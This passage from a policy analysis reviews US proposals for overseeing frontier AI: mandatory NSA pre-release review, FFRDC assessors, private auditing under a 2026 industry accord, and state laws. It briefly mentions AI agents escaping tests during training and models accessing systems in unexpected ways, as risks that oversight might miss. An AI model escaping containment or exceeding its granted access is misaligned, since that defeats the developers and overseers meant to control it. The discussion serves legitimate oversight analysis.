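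Establishing the center in law also wouldn't make it politically independent. The Commerce Secretary would appoint the director, and nothing in the bill protects the director from dismissal. The secretary would have to send Congress an annual report on the center's budget, goals and staffing gaps, so lawmakers would at least learn if an administration neglected the center. The original text expires five years after becoming law, so it wouldn't make the center permanent either.

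Obernolte's bill is one of several that he and Representative Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, split from the 269-page Great American AI Act, because as many as eight committees would have had to consider the whole act. Saxena (2026) reports in *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* that none of these bills had reached the House floor by September 17, and that Obernolte hoped to recombine them for a vote in December. According to Vedomosti, House Republicans still hoped for this in late November.

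### Mandatory review by the NSA

Under the American AI Security Act, developers would no longer decide whether to give the NSA access to their models. Representative Josh Gottheimer introduced the bill on November 10, 2026, with Mike Lawler, a New York Republican. According to MeriTalk, the Commerce Department would write the regulations in coordination with the Defense Department and the NSA, and developers would have to give the NSA access to a covered model, or a substantially modified version of one, before releasing it. They would also have to provide information about its training, safety tests and planned deployment. The NSA would look for capabilities that could enable serious cyberattacks or help someone make chemical, biological or radiological weapons.

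The NSA would have 30 days and could extend that once by another 30. The developer would generally have to carry out the NSA's recommendations before releasing the model. But if the government missed its deadline, the developer could release the model anyway.

That last rule is the sponsors' strongest answer to the objection about delay, because no developer would have to wait indefinitely for an overworked agency. Gottheimer also denies that he wants to slow the industry. New Jersey 101.5's *NJ congressman wants AI safety checks before powerful models go public* quotes him as saying the purpose is to "win the race the right way".

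The same rule makes the law's effectiveness depend on how many testers the NSA has. If it has enough cleared testers for two reviews at a time, and each takes the full 60 days, it can finish about 12 a year. If developers submit 20 model versions in a year, about eight can go on sale without a completed review. Submitting several models in the same month would make this more likely, whether or not developers intended it. But without the rule, a shortage of testers would hold up every developer in the queue, including those with harmless models. Congress could reduce the problem by paying for more reviewers, or by letting the NSA finish a late review after release and still require changes.

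Much would depend on how the regulations define a substantial modification. A narrow definition would let a developer greatly improve a model's hacking skills by giving it new tools, without another review. If the definition were broad, a company could have to wait a month to release a security fix, so the regulations would probably need an exception for urgent repairs.

Senators Josh Hawley, a Missouri Republican, and Richard Blumenthal, a Connecticut Democrat, had earlier proposed a different compulsory scheme. Biometric Update's *Bill before Congress would push federal oversight into frontier AI* describes a testing program at the Energy Department for every developer whose systems exceed a set amount of computing, with steep daily fines for those that don't take part. Officials can apply a computing threshold before anyone has tested the model, but the threshold is a poor measure of danger,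 since a small model trained to hack may be riskier than a large one trained to translate.

Like Executive Order 14409, both schemes would miss an agent that escapes from a test while its developer is still training it.

Gottheimer's bill went to the House Energy and Commerce and Intelligence committees less than two months before the end of the Congress. It will almost certainly lapse, and its sponsors would then have to reintroduce it.

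### Nonprofit research centers as assessors

The Federation of American Scientists objects to the NSA both setting and applying the threshold for covered models. It proposes an outside check by federally funded research and development centers (FFRDCs), which are research organizations that work for a government sponsor under long-term agreements restricting what else they can do.

The Defense Department would designate some of these centers as outside assessors of the evaluations. The proposal names MITRE's National Security Engineering Center, MIT's Lincoln Laboratory, Carnegie Mellon's Software Engineering Institute and a center at the Institute for Defense Analyses. All four have worked on AI or cybersecurity and have relationships with the agencies involved. Cleared officials would still make the final decision. The Federation compares this arrangement to FedRAMP, the federal program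 for approving cloud services, in which an independent assessor examines each service and the government decides whether to authorize it.

For its purpose, this design handles the shortage of cleared staff better than the others. A new private auditor would have to recruit hackers, get them clearances and build secure rooms, whereas these centers already have both the staff and the rooms. The centers also don't depend on AI developers for money, so they have less reason to be lenient with them.

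However, the centers depend on the Defense Department, which includes the NSA. A center that tells the NSA its threshold is wrong may be criticizing part of its main customer. The Federation treats independence mainly as independence from developers, which addresses only half of its own objection. One remedy would be for the assessors to send a classified copy of their findings directly to the congressional intelligence committees.

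Another objection is that an extra assessor takes time and money in a process that allows only 30 days. The Federation considers this manageable because the centers already have contracts, facilities and staff. Its argument is plausible for checking the benchmarks, which the centers could do once and update between models. It is less convincing if they have to repeat the tests on every model, since their specialists already have other projects.

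The Federation also wants NIST to consult the NSA and CISA and then publish the missing criteria for "trusted partners". The criteria would describe the capabilities a partner needs without revealing which companies qualified. Publishing them would address much of the complaint about favoritism at little risk to security, and NIST could do it without building anything.

The FFRDC proposal dates from October 2026, and no bill contains it. The administration could probably adopt most of it through existing contracts, without waiting for Congress. But officials would have to invite an outside check on their own judgments.

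### Private auditors

The White House has favored an approach that needs little federal capacity. In an accord of September 29, 2026, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI agreed to internal controls and outside audits. Its formal title is the "Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities" (Duball, *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*). Trump described the approach as "self-policing" (NPR, *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development*, 2026), although the accord leaves room for regulation later.

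At the follow-up meeting on December 3, the companies accepted deadlines and agreed to announce a process for internal controls that make sure "models do not access digital or technical systems in unexpected ways", CNA reports. These controls matter because the federal tests mostly miss actions that agents take without instructions. An auditor with continuing access could check a developer's isolation and logs during training, but a government tester who sees the model 30 days before release can't.

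An audit doesn't necessarily include testing, though, because auditors can confirm that a company has a monitoring system and follows its own procedures without trying to make a model misbehave. Nothing announced in December requires auditors to run their own attacks or publish what they find.

The main worry is capture, because the developer chooses and pays the auditor. With only six signatories, an auditor that loses one client loses a sixth of the market. AP's *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI’s worst harms* (2026) reports that supporters of regulation consider it an unacceptable risk to leave the matter to the companies. One of them is Nat Purser of the AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute, which wants compulsory audits for all frontier developers. She argues that oversight is getting harder as models become more powerful, which, if true, would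 also make a lenient auditor harder to catch.

Defenders of private auditing can point to NIST's encryption program, where the laboratories also work for the companies they examine but can lose their accreditation. The Great American AI Act would set up a similar system for AI. CAISI would license "independent verification organizations", and developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue would have to hire one. The auditor would check whether the developer follows its own safety framework and whether the framework is adequate, then report to CAISI. The check on adequacy is essential because a developer could otherwise pass by promising very little.

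Licensing auditors works only if CAISI can recognize a bad audit. AI tests lack the known correct outputs that encryption tests have, so CAISI would need to repeat some of the auditors' tests. Private auditing would therefore reduce CAISI's workload, but it would still need its own testers. The draft has each developer hire its own auditor. Congress could further weaken auditors' financial incentive to favor developers by having developers pay into a common fund and letting CAISI assign the auditors.

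Obernolte and Trahan moved the audit provisions into a separate bill, the FRONTIER Act (H.R. 9925), on July 23. Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026) describes requirements that vary with the developer's size. The bill went to the Energy and Commerce Committee, where Obernolte hoped for a hearing in November.

Some states have acted first. California, New York and Illinois have safety laws for frontier models. As of June 2026, only the Illinois law required third-party audits, according to DLA Piper's *Unpacking the Great American AI Act* (2026). Virginia told its officials to study whether a system of independent verifiers would work. A state audit law gives auditors a legal basis that the accord lacks, and since the leading developers sell their models nationwide, one large state could influence practice everywhere. But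 states don't have the NSA's secrets or the nuclear laboratories' specialists, so they can't easily check an audit of the most dangerous capabilities.

The June draft would also have imposed a three-year block on state laws governing how developers build AI models. Civil society groups and many Democrats opposed the block, while supporters argued that companies shouldn't face 50 sets of rules. Trahan has since moved toward the critics. *US Congress Eyes Defense Bill to Curb AI Chip Exports to China* (Kasanmascheff, 2026) reports that her revised outline of November 19 would set a federal minimum and generally let states enforce laws that protect people at least as well. Illinois could probably keep its audits under that version.

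### What the new Congress could change

Any bill that hasn't passed by January 3, 2027, lapses, and its supporters will have to start again in a very different Congress. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that Democrats won at least 259 House seats to the Republicans' 173 and lead 56 to 44 in the Senate.

Even with those large majorities, the main obstacles would be the filibuster and a possible veto. Most bills need 60 Senate votes to get past a filibuster, so Democrats would need four Republicans. Overriding a Trump veto would take 67 senators and 290 representatives if everyone voted, including 11 Republican senators and about 31 Republican representatives. The nonprofit 80,000 Hours, which favors stronger AI rules, thinks 60 Senate votes are probably within reach for an AI bill but expects an override to be very difficult.

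Mandatory NSA review is the proposal most at risk of a veto. Trump's June order explicitly rejected compulsory licensing, and Gottheimer's bill would make release depend on the NSA's recommendations. Compulsory audits might have a better chance, since the accord already commits the largest developers to hiring auditors. Representative Sam Liccardo, a California Democrat, told Saxena that both large developers and safety advocates support disclosure and third-party auditing. Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026) also reports bipartisan support for compulsory risk frameworks, but describes the scope and timing of any law as uncertain under divided government.

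Funding for CAISI is easier to secure. Congress can put it in a spending bill or the annual defense bill, which a president is reluctant to veto because of everything else in it. 80,000 Hours calls funding for the center the most obvious thing to include in such a deal. The TEST AI Act, which has sponsors from both parties and imposes no requirements on companies, could also be attached to a larger bill, as the National AI Initiative Act was.

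Democrats must first decide who will write the legislation. Senator Chris Van Hollen of Maryland wants a joint House and Senate committee on AI, and Hakeem Jeffries, who is due to become House speaker, hasn't ruled out a select panel. Some incoming committee leaders oppose a new panel because it would take work away from them. The dispute could delay a broad bill like the FRONTIER Act more than a funding increase, because funding goes through the appropriations committees.

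Congress can also investigate without the president's signature. From January, Democratic committee leaders will be able to subpoena the testing framework that the administration refused to release, question CAISI's former directors under oath and ask developers which models they withheld from testing. The administration could resist in court for months. Companies would find it harder to refuse, so they may tell Congress what the federal tests have covered before the government does.
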